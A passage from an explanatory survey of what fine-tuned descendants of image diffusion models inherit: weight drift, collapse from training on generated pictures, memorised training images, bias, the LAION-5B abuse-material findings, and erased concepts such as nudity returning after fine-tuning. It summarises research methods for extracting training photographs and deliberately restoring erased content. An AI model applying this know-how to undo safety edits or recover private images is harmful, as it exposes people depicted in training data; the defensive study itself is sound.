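For the DreamBooth results in the table, the training data included ordinary pictures of the same kind of subject, a precaution built into the method. Without these pictures, accuracy on CIFAR10 fell to 63.24%. With 50 of them it was 76.10%, and with 2,000 it was only 77.12%. Laria and colleagues got closer to the base model by penalising the new model whenever its noise estimates for the ordinary pictures differed from the original's. This raised CIFAR10 accuracy to 80.98%, though the worst aircraft class still lost 48 points.

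That remedy keeps the new model close to its parent whether or not the parent's behaviour is desirable, so it might also help to preserve a hidden fault or backdoor. The experiment didn't test this.

The effect occurs in more than one model design. DreamBooth caused similar shifts in the image models Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, FLUX.1-dev and Sana. Three methods of removing nudity and other explicit content, and three of quantisation, also caused similar shifts. These comparisons measured only the similarity of pictures and did not use the labelling test.

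### Adding one subject after another

Smith, Hsu and colleagues (2023), in *Continual Diffusion*, taught Stable Diffusion several subjects in sequence and found that adding a new one reduced the quality of earlier, similar ones. Adding a second face to a model is therefore more likely to damage the first face than to damage a landscape style. *ConceptGuard* (2025) also reports that features of different subjects can blend. In a chain of fine-tunes, this could leave a descendant with traces of a face or character that its owner never added and can't generate on purpose.

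*Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting and Mode Collapse in Text-to-Image Diffusion via Latent Replay* (2025) points out that people usually customise a model for one subject, or for several at the same time. The customisation methods were not designed for repeated updates, and each new round can overwrite weights the model needs to generate an earlier subject.

The usual remedies are hard to apply when strangers fine-tune a model one after another. According to *How to Continually Adapt Text-to-Image Diffusion Models for Flexible Customization?* (2024), methods for teaching a network new things in sequence mostly replay some of the old pictures, train the new model to imitate the old one, or add new parts to the network. Replay requires the earlier training pictures, which a downloaded checkpoint doesn't include. It also requires knowing what to protect. People can deliberately preserve an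 advertised character, but whether a behaviour nobody knows about survives is left to chance.

### Training on generated pictures

Models can also affect each other through the pictures they generate. Hobbyists collect training images from the internet, where many are now generated by other models. Yoon, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Model Collapse in the Self-Consuming Chain of Diffusion Finetuning*, tested an extreme version of this. They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 with LoRA on real pictures, used it to generate one new picture per caption, and trained on those pictures in the next round. They ran six rounds on each of four collections: 1,008 Pokémon, 1,000 celebrity photographs, 832 butterfly photographs and 391 simple drawings.

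Each round of fine-tuning started from the original Stable Diffusion weights, W₀, so the weights after round k were W₀ + Δₖ, where Δₖ is the change from that round alone. Any damage that built up over the rounds must have been passed on through the training images.

Picture quality began to fall in the third round, and within two or three more rounds the pictures were unrecognisable. Mixing in real pictures helped, but even with 90% real pictures in every round, a standard measure of distance from the originals doubled over six rounds. The paper is inconsistent about how small a share of generated pictures is enough to start the decline. The text gives 5% for Pokémon and 2% for celebrities, while the captions to the sample pictures give 10% and 5%.

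The setting that mattered most was the guidance scale, which controls how strongly the prompt steers the picture. At each denoising step, the software estimates the noise with the prompt and without it, then combines the two:

estimate = without + s × (with − without)

A guidance scale s of 7.5 is common because it gives attractive pictures, but over several rounds it led to garish colours and repeated patterns. At a scale of 1, the pictures became blurrier until they had no structure left. Intermediate values (2.5 for the Pokémon and drawings, 1.5 for the photographs) slowed the decline, but the 2.5 setting also failed when Yoon and colleagues ran the chain for twelve rounds. A corrected procedure, which randomly omits captions in training and lowers the guidance as each picture takes shape, kept quality steady for all twelve rounds.

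They explain the decline by analogy with breeding. If a farmer always breeds from the tallest animals, average height rises in every generation. High guidance similarly favours pictures with a lot of fine detail, and the next model learns from those. In their equations, the variation among pictures eventually settles down, but the average keeps moving by a constant amount per round:

c₁c₂σ / √(1 − c₂)

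Here σ is the spread due to chance rather than inheritance, and c₁ and c₂ depend on which part of the population breeds. If only the top half breeds, the average moves by about 0.36σ per round. Yoon and colleagues matched the measured detail in their pictures by treating a scale of 7.5 as breeding from the top 5%. They chose that percentage to fit the data, so the match makes steady drift plausible but doesn't test it independently.

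In a separate experiment, the same model was repeatedly fine-tuned on its own pictures, so the weight differences did accumulate. The pictures collapsed at guidance scales of 1 and 7.5 but stayed good at 2.5. This setup is closer to a chain of checkpoints, although a single team used the same prompts and settings throughout.

### How far the results extend to long chains

How far repeated fine-tuning moves the weights depends on the direction of each round's change. Suppose each round moves them by the same distance d. If the directions are unrelated, n rounds move the weights about d√n in total, so four rounds take them only twice as far as one. If all four go in the same direction, the total is 4d, and if later rounds reverse earlier ones, it could be close to zero. The loss of accuracy can't be calculated from the distance alone, because the network is nonlinear. So although DreamBooth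 lowered accuracy on CIFAR10 by 5.7 points, five rounds by five people wouldn't necessarily lower it by 28.

The breeding analogy fits changes that keep going in the same direction, which is likely when every round uses the same recipe. People who train independently on different subjects may produce changes that partly cancel out, but they may also share habits, such as using high guidance or small sets of similar pictures, that push their models in the same direction. The experiments described here don't show which effect is stronger, because one team controlled every step in each experiment. Laria and colleagues got stable results when they extended their labelling test to as many as 100 subjects, but this didn't make the chain of fine-tuning rounds longer.

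Most recorded image models have few generations of ancestors, so a single step is the right comparison for them. It is much less informative about a merge of merges such as Hyphoria.

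## What do descendants inherit from the original training data?

Every descendant of Stable Diffusion starts from weights that someone else trained on pictures from the web. The person fine-tuning the model never handles those pictures, and a short training run on a new subject may leave most of what the model learned from them in place. A descendant can inherit the ability to produce near copies of particular training pictures, as well as general tendencies, such as usually drawing men when asked for an engineer. Near copies are easier to trace because researchers can compare a generated picture with the training set.

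### Copies of training pictures

A model has memorised a training picture if someone can get it to produce a near copy. To measure how near, Nasr, Hayes and colleagues (2023), in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*, calculated a distance between two pictures a and b, each made of d numbers:

distance = √(Σ(aᵢ − bᵢ)² / d)

The distance ranges from 0 to 1, and a picture counted as extracted if it was at most 0.15 away from a training picture. Saving a picture as a medium-quality JPEG moves it by about 0.02. When asked for a photograph of Barack Obama, Stable Diffusion produced a recognisable portrait that was more than 0.3 away from every training picture, so it didn't count. The definition therefore leaves out new pictures of real people, even though these can also harm someone's privacy.

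"Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models" looked for copied pictures where copying was most likely. Stable Diffusion 1.4 was trained on 160 million pictures, many of them duplicates. The study took the captions of the 350,000 most duplicated pictures and generated 500 pictures from each, 175 million in all. Different starting noise normally gives different pictures, so the study flagged a caption if at least 10 of its 500 pictures were nearly identical. Of the flagged pictures, 94 were close enough to a training picture to meet the study's distance limit. Manual inspection of the top 1,000 candidates brought the total to 109, although the paper also reports that this step added 13, which would make 107. A recognisable person was the main subject of 58% of the extracted pictures.

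Most of the extracted pictures had at least 100 near-duplicates in the training set, partly because the search focused on heavily duplicated pictures. However, a separate search for the 10,000 most unusual training pictures found no copies in Stable Diffusion. Imagen, a larger model that Google had not released, reproduced 3 of 500 unusual pictures and 23 of its 1,000 most duplicated ones. Memorisation therefore varies a lot with a model's size and training.

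That search relied on known captions, which someone who downloads a hobbyist's checkpoint may not have. *Cyclic Denoising Reveals Ultrastable Memories in Diffusion Models* (2026) reports finding possible copies of training pictures from the denoising behaviour of a single checkpoint, without using captions or the original pictures.

### Copies that survived in two published descendants

Webster (2023), in *A Reproducible Extraction of Training Images from Diffusion Models*, tested whether popular descendants still reproduced training pictures that the base model had memorised. Because memorised pictures tend to appear after a single denoising step, when other pictures are still blurred, searching the captions of the 2 million most duplicated pictures took little compute. Webster then gave other models the captions that had produced copies. Two of these models were descendants of Stable Diffusion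 1: OpenJourney, which its makers fine-tuned on pictures from Midjourney, and Realistic Vision, which specialises in photographic images.

The counts separate three types of copy. An exact copy matches the training picture that was paired with the caption. A template copy matches that picture except in one area. For example, the carpet in a furniture advertisement may be a different colour. A retrieved copy matches another training picture.

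| Model | Exact | Template | Retrieved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1 | 71 | 45 | 37 | 153 |
| OpenJourney | 73 | 29 | 14 | 116 |
| Realistic Vision | 90 | 32 | 15 | 137 |
| Stable Diffusion 2 | 4 | 21 | 0 | 25 |

Most of the copying survived in both descendants, though the total number of copies fell by about 10% in Realistic Vision and 24% in OpenJourney. Webster concludes that Realistic Vision makes the problem worse, which is true of exact copies but not of the total. Some pictures may have moved from one type of copy to another. The test could not reveal pictures that only the descendants reproduce, because the captions came from searches on Stable Diffusion.

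Stable Diffusion 2 did much better because its developers removed duplicates before training it. A hobbyist who starts from version 1 can't do this because the duplicates have already affected its weights.

### How fine-tuning changes the leak

In *Shake to Leak*, Li, Hong and colleagues (2024) found that fine-tuning can make a base model's training pictures harder or easier to recover, depending on the pictures used for fine-tuning. They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.1 and tested it in two ways on photographs of 40 celebrities.

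The first test was membership inference, in which software guesses from the model's behaviour whether a given photograph was in the training set. The score was AUC, the probability that the software ranks a random training photograph above a random outside one. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The second test was a count of the training photographs that the model reproduced in 5,000 generated pictures of each celebrity.

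These are the results for one fine-tuning method, DreamBooth combined with LoRA:

| Pictures used for fine-tuning | AUC | Training photographs extracted per celebrity |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 0.712 | 0 |
| Unrelated pictures | 0.698 | 0 |
| New photographs of the same celebrity | 0.705 | 12.1 |
| The model's own pictures of the celebrity | 0.766 | 15.8 |
| The original training photographs | 0.783 | 20.6 |

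Fine-tuning on unrelated pictures slightly reduced how much the model leaked about its original training photographs. Training all the weights on such pictures lowered the AUC further, to 0.682. Adding random noise to the weights also lowered it, to 0.642 at the highest noise level tested. All these values are well above 0.5, the AUC expected from guessing, so the model still carried information about those photographs.

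An attacker can make the model leak more of its original training photographs without having any of them. They ask the model for pictures of a celebrity, fine-tune it on those pictures, and ask again. The first set contained no near copies by the paper's criterion, so the later copies probably came from information already in the weights. A result with Textual Inversion also supports this. The method changes only the vectors for a few words in the prompt, about 9,200 numbers, and leaves the denoiser unchanged, but it still led to 14.2 extracted photographs per celebrity.

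In a second round of training, Li and colleagues used pictures of other subjects to teach the model a new word meaning "was in the training set". When they added that word to the prompts, the number of extracted photographs rose to 44.8 per celebrity.

The row for new photographs of the same celebrity is the most relevant to hobbyists. An adapter made to draw a real person, like the thousands on Civitai, might reproduce photographs from the base model's training set that the adapter's maker has never seen. But only about half of the pictures the software flagged as copies in this test were actually copies, and the experiment used celebrities with many photographs online. The paper also gives its distance limit as 0.1 in one place and 0.15 in another, so its counts aren't directly comparable with the 94 pictures from the earlier study.

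### Copies of the fine-tuning pictures

Descendants can also memorise the pictures used to fine-tune them, and pass those on too. *Leveraging Model Guidance to Extract Training Data from Personalized Diffusion Models* (2024) describes a way to recover fine-tuning pictures from checkpoints published online. After several rounds of fine-tuning, a checkpoint could contain near copies of pictures from the base model's training data and from the private collections of several strangers.

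*Broken Memories* (2026) found that fine-tuning Stable Diffusion 1.4 produced weaker memorisation than the original training had. This is unlikely to hold for all fine-tuning, because memorisation depends on how often the model sees each image. To study copying, *Memorization Lives in a Few Attention Heads* (2026) fine-tuned the same model on 2,500 captioned pictures for 500 passes. Ordinary personal fine-tuning can involve similar repetition. If a hobbyist trains on four photographs for 1,000 steps, one photograph per step, the model sees each of them 250 times.

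It may be possible to remove some of this copying from an adapter without knowing what it memorised. Yu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Filtering Memorization from Parameter-Space in Diffusion Models*, split an adapter's correction into simple parts:

BA = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + … + σᵣuᵣvᵣᵀ

Each part responds to one input pattern, v, and produces one output pattern, u, with strength σ. The researchers then measured how closely each pair of patterns lined up with the strongest patterns in the base model's matrix. They reasoned that a general skill, such as a drawing style, mostly reuses patterns the base model already has, while a copy of a particular picture needs its own patterns.

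One experiment tested this with adapters trained on data that included 50 marker pictures, each repeated 50 times. When only the well-aligned parts of each adapter were kept, copying of the marker pictures fell to the base model's level and the generated pictures still looked good. Copying persisted and quality dropped when only the other parts were kept.

A softer version of the filter, which shrinks the poorly aligned parts, lowered a copy-similarity score for celebrity photographs on Stable Diffusion 1.5 from 0.93 to 0.52. Removing duplicates before training gave a score of 0.53, so the filter did about as well without access to the training pictures. However, it changes only the adapter, so it does not remove pictures that the base model memorised.

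### Bias across published models

A bias shows up only across many pictures, and a descendant's bias can come from the base model, from the new training pictures or from both. Vice, Akhtar and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Bias in over 100 Text-to-Image Generative Models*, tested 103 models released between August 2022 and December 2024. They asked each model for three pictures of each of 100 objects, and used other models to caption and classify the results. They then combined three measurements:

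score = −[ln B + ln(1 − H) + ln(1 − M)]

H measures the mismatch between the objects in the prompt and those in the picture. If someone asks for an apple on a table and gets an apple, a table and a tree, two of the three objects match, so H is 1 − 2/3, or about 0.33. M is how often the classifier fails to recognise the requested object. B measures how evenly the unrequested objects are spread and is low when the same few keep appearing. A higher score means more bias. Stable Diffusion 1.4 scored −1.64.

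| Type of model | Average score | Requested object not recognised |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose | −1.596 | 0.2% |
| Photorealistic | −1.595 | 0.04% |
| Art | −1.158 | 5.4% |
| Anime | −1.150 | 8.3% |

These scores don't measure social bias. If an anime model puts a character into a picture of an apple, its score gets worse, even though its users may want the character. Models also vary a great deal within each group, and the least biased of all 103 was an art model.

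The study can't separate inherited bias from added bias because it doesn't compare each model with its parent. Its groups don't separate base models from descendants either. SDXL, a base model, is in the photorealistic group, while Juggernaut XL, which descends from SDXL, is in the general-purpose group. The higher averages for art and anime models suggest that specialised training added some bias, but they don't show how much the models inherited.

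Most studies of social bias have covered only a few models. In *A Large Scale Analysis of Gender Biases in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) gave five models 3,217 prompts that didn't mention gender and analysed about 2.3 million resulting pictures. The models mostly showed women in caring roles and men in technical or physical work. *BiasIG* (2026) tested eight models and found that racial bias persisted even where gender bias had decreased. The eight include SDXL and three faster versions of it, which would be expected to share some of its biases. But models with no common ancestor can also share a stereotype if they learned from similar pictures on the web.

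Researchers can run a better test when the adapter is kept as a separate file, because they can use the same prompts and starting noise with the adapter off and then on. Suppose the base model draws men for 80% of "engineer" prompts, and this rises to 90% with the adapter, which has therefore added 10 points. The other 80 may not all be inherited, because the adapter's training pictures might have produced a similar bias on a neutral base. Researchers could check this by training a different base model on the same pictures, or the original base on a more balanced set. They can't make even the first comparison with a merged checkpoint whose parents are unknown.

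### The LAION-5B case

In 2022, the German non-profit LAION published LAION-5B, a list of links to more than five billion pictures on the web, with captions. Developers trained the first versions of Stable Diffusion on parts of it. *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (Thiel, 2023), a report published by the Stanford Internet Observatory on 20 December 2023, found child sexual abuse material among the linked pictures. 404 Media's *Massive AI Dataset Back Online After Being ‘Cleaned’ of Child Sexual Abuse* puts the count at more than 3,000 suspected instances, about a third of them verified.

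LAION took its datasets offline and told Fortune (2023) that it wanted to make sure they were safe before republishing them. It released a cleaned version in August 2024, with thousands of links removed.

Accounts differ on whether the material reached the models. In *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse*, the Stanford Internet Observatory states that it did. Stability AI, which funded Stable Diffusion's development, said that its filters removed unsafe content before training, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Stanford Internet Observatory finds 3,200 images of suspected child sexual abuse material* (2023). Thiel told 404 Media that anyone who downloaded the full dataset had the material unless they took extraordinary measures to keep it out.

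A model didn't necessarily train on every picture linked in LAION-5B. The link may have been dead, a filter may have removed the picture, or the developer may have used a different part of the list. Even if a base model trained on a picture, it probably can't reproduce it closely, since the 2023 search recovered about a hundred pictures from a training set of 160 million. Heavily duplicated pictures are the most likely exceptions, and the Stanford researchers were particularly concerned about victims who appear in the data many times.

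Training pictures can also affect a model without leaving copies, as the portrait of Obama shows. The Stanford researchers thought it likely that the material had made AI tools better at generating harmful pictures. The effect on a particular descendant also depends on its later training, so its ancestry is a reason for concern but doesn't establish what it can produce.

*Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data* (Hendrix, 2023) names Stable Diffusion 1.5 as one of the models trained on the dataset. The model's original Hugging Face page was deleted, but the deletion alone doesn't show that the dataset was the reason.

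A weights file works without the dataset or the page it came from, so neither LAION's withdrawal nor the deletion affected the copies and descendants already in circulation. LAION's cleaned list can help only with models trained on it later. A new adapter for Stable Diffusion 1.5 still runs on the old weights. Thiel's recommendations also cover altering existing models, but altering a checkpoint doesn't change descendants made earlier, and later fine-tuning may bring back what the developers erased.

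## Do removed concepts return after ordinary fine-tuning?

A developer may discover that a finished model can draw something it shouldn't, such as a particular person or explicit content. The thorough remedy is to remove the relevant pictures from the training data and retrain from scratch, but that costs as much as the first training run, so developers usually edit the existing weights instead. Other people can then download the edited checkpoint and fine-tune it. In several experiments, harmless fine-tuning undid most of the edit, though some erasure methods resisted this far better than others.

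### How developers erase a concept

One way to remove a concept is to retrain the denoiser so that the concept's name no longer steers the picture towards it. The guidance formula given earlier, without + s × (with − without), steers towards a prompt when s is positive. As Kim, Choi and colleagues explain in *Safety Alignment Backfires* (2024), a method called ESD (Erased Stable Diffusion) trains the model to respond to the concept's name with the estimate that a negative s would give. A related method, SDD, aims for s = 0, so that the name has no more effect than an empty prompt. Suppose one number in the noise estimate is 10 without the prompt and 14 with it. SDD trains the model to output 10, and ESD with s = −1 trains it to output 6.

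Another approach is to edit the cross-attention layers, which link words to parts of the picture. UCE (Unified Concept Editing) does this with a single calculation and no training. For each phrase c that the developer wants to erase, they choose a more general phrase g, such as "a person" for an actor's name. UCE then replaces the old matrix W₀ with a new matrix W that keeps two kinds of error small:

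‖Wc − W₀g‖² for each erased phrase c, and ‖Wk − W₀k‖² for each phrase k that should keep working

The name then has roughly the effect that "a person" used to have. The calculation is very fast. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) erased parachutes from Stable Diffusion 1.4 in *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization*. UCE took 1.4 seconds, and ESD took about three and a half hours.

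MACE (Mass Concept Erasure) combines the two approaches. It first edits the cross-attention layers by calculation, then trains LoRA adapters to suppress any remaining attention between the image and the concept. SalUn and SHS find the weights that most influence the concept and retrain those. EraseDiff also uses retraining.

### Fine-tuning on other people's faces

In *Unstable Unlearning*, Suriyakumar, Alur and colleagues (2024) tested all seven of these methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4. They erased a concept, checked that it was gone, fine-tuned the edited model on pictures without it, and then checked whether it had returned. They call the return of an erased concept "resurgence".

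They set four tasks, each with its own automatic judge:

- For celebrities, they erased 100 people and fine-tuned on 250 pictures of ten others. A face classifier then tried to name the person in each new picture.
- For copyright, they erased Iron Man and fine-tuned on other fictional characters. A model that answers questions about pictures judged whether he was there.
- For objects, they erased cars, ships and birds and fine-tuned on things such as trout, bees and roses. CLIP judged the results.
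- For unsafe content, they erased hate, self-harm, violence and harassment and fine-tuned on harmless prompts from the same collection. A classifier called Q16 flagged inappropriate pictures.

Fine-tuning lasted 1,000 steps, about as long as a typical DreamBooth run. The table shows the share of pictures in which the judge found the erased concept before and after fine-tuning, averaged over three random seeds.

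| Method | Celebrities | Iron Man | Objects | Unsafe content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 0.144 → 0.950 | 0.000 → 0.100 | 0.192 → 0.990 | 0.547 → 0.840 |
| SDD | 0.556 → 0.965 | 0.000 → 0.100 | 0.000 → 0.355 | no result |
| EraseDiff | 0.000 → 0.693 | 0.000 → 0.367 | 0.002 → 0.995 | 0.317 → 0.876 |
| SHS | 0.075 → 0.893 | 0.000 → 0.133 | 0.399 → 0.999 | 0.403 → 0.848 |
| SalUn | 0.363 → 0.939 | 0.000 → 0.100 | 0.831 → 0.913 | 0.840 → 0.872 |
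| MACE | 0.042 → 0.391 | 0.100 → 0.267 | 0.045 → 0.033 | 0.275 → 0.319 |
| UCE | 0.001 → 0.004 | 0.000 → 0.000 | 0.023 → 0.030 | 0.649 → 0.670 |

After the erasure method ESD was used to remove a celebrity, a classifier still recognised that person in about one picture in seven. After the model was fine-tuned on ten other people, the classifier recognised the erased celebrity in 95% of pictures. With the same fine-tuning, two other erasure methods held up better: MACE lost about a third of its effect and UCE lost almost none.

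A small change in the table can mean that a method erased little to begin with, rather than that its erasure was durable. UCE went only from 0.649 to 0.670 on unsafe content, but the test used prompts that had already produced inappropriate pictures at least 70% of the time, so UCE had removed little. UCE works best when a concept is tied to particular words, such as a celebrity's name, and a prompt can lead to a violent picture without any obvious word for violence. SalUn also changed little on objects because 83% of the pictures still showed them after erasure. SDD has no result for unsafe content because it damaged the model so badly that the model could no longer draw anything.

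The Iron Man column is weaker evidence than the others because it rests on five prompts, and the uncertainty ranges of the two MACE figures overlap. Suriyakumar and colleagues also write that MACE showed modest resurgence on all four tasks, but their figure for objects fell.

They repeated three of the tasks on Stable Diffusion 2.1 with ESD, SDD and UCE. With ESD, fine-tuning again brought back celebrities (the score rose from 0.291 to 0.929) and unsafe content (0.155 to 0.780), but not Iron Man. With UCE, the celebrity score again barely changed, from 0.002 to 0.004.

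Erased concepts began to return after very little fine-tuning. In a version of the test that used MACE to erase ten celebrities, their faces reappeared in 12% of pictures after 20 steps, and in 16% when the researchers trained for the full 1,000 steps on only 50 pictures. Erasing more concepts at once made resurgence worse for ESD but not for the other six methods.

Suriyakumar and colleagues describe the fine-tuning pictures as seemingly unrelated to the erased concepts, but pictures of ten celebrities have a good deal in common with pictures of a hundred others, so we can't infer from this result how fine-tuning on landscapes would turn out. The pictures also came from an image generator. If the generator was the unedited Stable Diffusion, training on its pictures may have pulled the weights back towards their original values more strongly than a hobbyist's own photographs would.

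UCE's durability is harder to attribute to how it was tested. The researchers fine-tuned all the weights after UCE but used LoRA after the other methods. They had first tried LoRA on the UCE models, found no resurgence, and switched to full fine-tuning to see whether that would cause any. They suspect that UCE holds up because it ties the name directly to a general phrase. MACE instead edits the words around the name and then relies partly on training, which later training can undo.

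### Cars in place of aeroplanes

Erased objects also appeared in pictures of other things. After the researchers erased cars with MACE and fine-tuned the model, the prompt "A photo of an airplane" produced a car. They call this incidental resurgence, and it means a user can encounter an erased concept without mentioning it.

Erased objects rarely appeared when the prompt asked for an object that the model was supposed to keep. Across 2,000 such prompts, the highest rate was 0.77%, or about 15 prompts, for SDD with five erased objects. UCE reached 0.37% with three erased objects, and SalUn, SHS and EraseDiff had no cases. At rates this low, some of the cases could be mistakes by the judge. The test covered only objects, and a stray car is harmless, but explicit pictures at the same rate would be a serious problem in an app for children.

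### Why fine-tuning can reach an erased concept

In the two-weight example earlier, the trigger weight never moved because the new data never involved it. Suriyakumar and colleagues analyse the opposite case, in which the new data do touch the erased concept slightly. Their model is much simpler than a real denoiser and consists of one matrix W, which multiplies the noisy input to estimate the noise. Let C be the set of directions that belong to the erased concept, and suppose erasure has been perfect, so that W has no component in C. Let S be the set of directions in which the fine-tuning examples push the weights. The paper then gives a minimum size for the push into C:

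push into C ≥ 2 √(1 − α) √γ

Here α measures how much of the input is picture, from 0 for pure noise to 1 for a clean picture. The overlap between S and C is γ, which is 0 when they are at right angles and 1 when S lies entirely inside C. Because of the square root, reducing the overlap to a hundredth reduces the minimum push only to a tenth. At α = 0.5, the minimum push is 1.41 for complete overlap and 0.14 for an overlap of 0.01.

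A second bound gives the minimum distance the weights then move. They move furthest when the new pictures vary little in the erased directions, because the data does little to constrain them there. At α = 0.9, cutting that variation from 1 to 0.01 makes the minimum movement about nine times larger. So even a weak push could have a large effect if the new pictures contain almost nothing of the concept.

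The paper concludes that some resurgence is inevitable whenever the overlap isn't zero. But its formula guarantees resurgence only if every direction of the new training overlaps with the concept, because γ is the smallest overlap that any direction in S has with C. Suppose fine-tuning changes the weights along two directions, one inside C and one at right angles to it. Then γ is zero and the bound guarantees nothing, even though one of the directions lies entirely within the erased concept.

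Movement in the erased directions also doesn't necessarily bring the concept back, because overlapping data can weaken a response as well as strengthen it, as the two-weight example showed. Suriyakumar and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know whether the analysis extends to real, nonlinear networks. The analysis gives a plausible reason why unrelated-looking pictures can disturb an erasure, but it can't predict how much of the concept will return or explain the gap between ESD and UCE.

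### Nudity after training on Pokémon

Kim and colleagues found the same effect with training pictures much further from the erased concept. They removed nudity from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and fine-tuned the model on one of three sets of drawings. The Pokémon set contains no people. The Naruto set shows cartoon characters, often human. The third set came from Danbooru, a site for anime drawings. Some of its pictures were suggestive, but the researchers checked by hand that none showed exposed body parts.

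They then gave the models explicit and suggestive prompts and used a detector, NudeNet, to count pictures with exposed body parts. These are the percentages:

| Erasure method | Type of training | Before fine-tuning | After Pokémon | After Naruto | After Danbooru |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 56.5 | 47.0 | 53.0 | 52.5 |
| ESD | All weights | 11.5 | 17.8 | 24.3 | 40.0 |
| ESD | LoRA | 4.5 | 12.0 | 14.0 | 25.3 |
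| SDD | All weights | 4.3 | 14.8 | 21.8 | 37.8 |
| SDD | LoRA | 3.7 | 21.3 | 27.5 | 38.5 |

Even fine-tuning on the Pokémon drawings brought back some nudity, and the sets with more human figures brought back more. The model can't have learned to draw naked bodies from the Pokémon drawings, so the ability must already have been in its weights. On prompts that asked for nothing explicit, the nudity rate for SDD with LoRA rose from 1% to 19% after training on Danbooru, compared with 14% for Stable Diffusion before any editing. NudeNet sometimes misclassifies balls and fruit as breasts, and Kim and colleagues advise against reading much into small differences, but most of the differences here are large.

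Nudity returned early in training, before the pictures started to look like the cartoons. Kim and colleagues infer that fine-tuning first reverses the safety edit and only then learns the new style. To check, they took the LoRA adapter trained on the Pokémon drawings and subtracted it from the original model. The resulting model drew less nudity than the original, as you would expect if the adapter contained roughly the opposite of the safety edit.

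This may also affect people who never used the edited model. In one demonstration, Kim and colleagues removed nudity from a model, then trained an adapter on it using five photographs of sports shoes. When they attached the adapter to the original Stable Diffusion, 62% of the pictures were harmful, compared with 32% for an adapter trained on the original model. This is a single example, but hobbyists often load adapters onto checkpoints other than the ones the adapters were trained on, and few people would think to test a shoe adapter for nudity.

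Kim and colleagues also fine-tuned FLUX.1-dev on the Pokémon drawings. Artists' signatures then appeared in 25% of its pictures, up from 3%, although the training drawings had none. They take this as a sign that fine-tuning reactivated something the model's developers had suppressed. But Black Forest Labs hasn't published what it did to make the model safe, so nobody outside the company can say whether it suppressed signatures. Drawings on the web often carry signatures, so a model that shifts towards drawings might add more of them even if none had been suppressed.

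### A safety adapter kept apart

Their remedy is to keep the safety edit in a separate LoRA adapter and detach it during fine-tuning. Let W₀ be the original weights, S the safety adapter and F the adapter for the new style. In ordinary practice, someone trains F on top of W₀ + S, so the training can learn to cancel S. Kim and colleagues train F on W₀ alone and add S back afterwards:

W = W₀ + S + F

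With ESD, the average rate of exposed body parts over the three sets of drawings was 6.1% using the method and 17.1% using ordinary LoRA fine-tuning. With SDD, the rates were 1.8% and 29.1%. In a separate DreamBooth test, the pictures resembled the new subject about as closely with the method as without it.

The remedy was less effective for a broader category of harmful pictures. ESD had only lowered the rate for these pictures from 82.0% to 41.4%. After fine-tuning with the separate adapter, the rate averaged 48.7%, compared with 66.6% after ordinary LoRA fine-tuning.

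If a later user leaves out S, nothing in the weights protects the model, because W₀ is the unedited Stable Diffusion. That model produced exposed body parts in 56.5% of the test pictures, and in around 50% after harmless fine-tuning. A user may leave out S without bad intent, because they don't know the second file exists or their software loads only one.

Fusing S into the checkpoint would prevent people from losing S, but the next person to fine-tune that checkpoint would again be training on top of the safety edit, which caused the problem in the first place. They could detach S first only if the model card mentioned it and they had a copy of the S file.

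The method suits a company that fine-tunes models for customers on its own servers, because the company can attach the adapter every time. Kim and colleagues mention such services as one of the two groups at risk. For weights that anyone can download, the method protects only people who want the protection and have been told how to keep it. It also requires developers to publish the unedited weights, which some would refuse to do.

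### Bringing a concept back on purpose

Li, Liu and colleagues tested whether a removed concept can be deliberately restored by fine-tuning. They removed Van Gogh's style from Stable Diffusion 1.4 with six methods, then trained each edited model on pictures in that style. They counted the style as absent if Van Gogh wasn't among an artist classifier's top ten predictions.

AdvUnlearn suppressed the style in 92% of pictures at first and in 72.5% after 100 steps of training. CeFlune, the researchers' own method, fell from 99% to 0%. ESD, UCE and two other methods ended between 1.5% and 18.5%.

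CeFlune did best of nine methods in a different set of tests, in which attackers left the weights unchanged and searched for prompts or other inputs that would bring out an erased concept. On average, these attacks succeeded 24% of the time against CeFlune and 30% against AdvUnlearn. A developer relying on those tests would have chosen CeFlune, even though it failed completely under retraining.

AdvUnlearn's advantage may partly depend on which part of the model it changes. According to *EAR* (2025), AdvUnlearn works better when it alters the CLIP text encoder rather than the denoiser. The version that Li, Liu and colleagues used to erase parachutes changed about 7.09 million weights, which matches the size of one layer of that encoder. Their restoration training changed only the denoiser, so it would have left an edit in the text encoder untouched. Hobbyists sometimes train both parts, which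 might give a different result.

In *Concept Score Relearning*, Tae, Zhang and colleagues (2026) restored nudity in models edited by six erasure methods. The average share of test images with explicit nudity rose from 8.6% to 40.3% on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and from 7.6% to 50.5% on FLUX.1-dev, so the weakness isn't limited to older designs. MACE held up best on Stable Diffusion, at 20%, but worst on FLUX, at 58%.

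These attacks make little practical difference for Stable Diffusion 1.4, since anyone can download the unedited model. They would matter more if a developer had released only the edited version of a model. But Tae and colleagues relied on the unedited original to guide their training, and an attacker wouldn't have it in that case.

### Blocked or removed?

*When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (2025) distinguishes two kinds of erasure method. Some guide the model away from a concept but leave the model's knowledge of it in place. Others make the model less able to draw the concept. These resist attacks better but can also damage related concepts.

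The celebrity experiment is good evidence that ESD blocks concepts without deleting them. After fine-tuning on pictures of ten people, the model drew a hundred other people recognisably in 95% of cases. Those pictures can't have taught it what the others look like, so the faces must have survived the erasure. The Pokémon results support the same conclusion for nudity.

Experiments that leave the weights unchanged also suggest that editing blocks concepts rather than erasing them. *Memories of Forgotten Concepts* (2024) found that edited models could still reproduce pictures of erased concepts from suitable starting noise, and concluded that earlier methods had not truly erased them. *VisualErase* (2026) cites related work that recovered erased concepts without using text. However, starting noise derived from a picture may retain some of that picture. Li, Liu and colleagues tested the effect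 of this on models edited with ESD. Their attack succeeded 95% of the time when it began from noise based on a real picture and 61% when it began from random noise, so the picture helped but wasn't essential.

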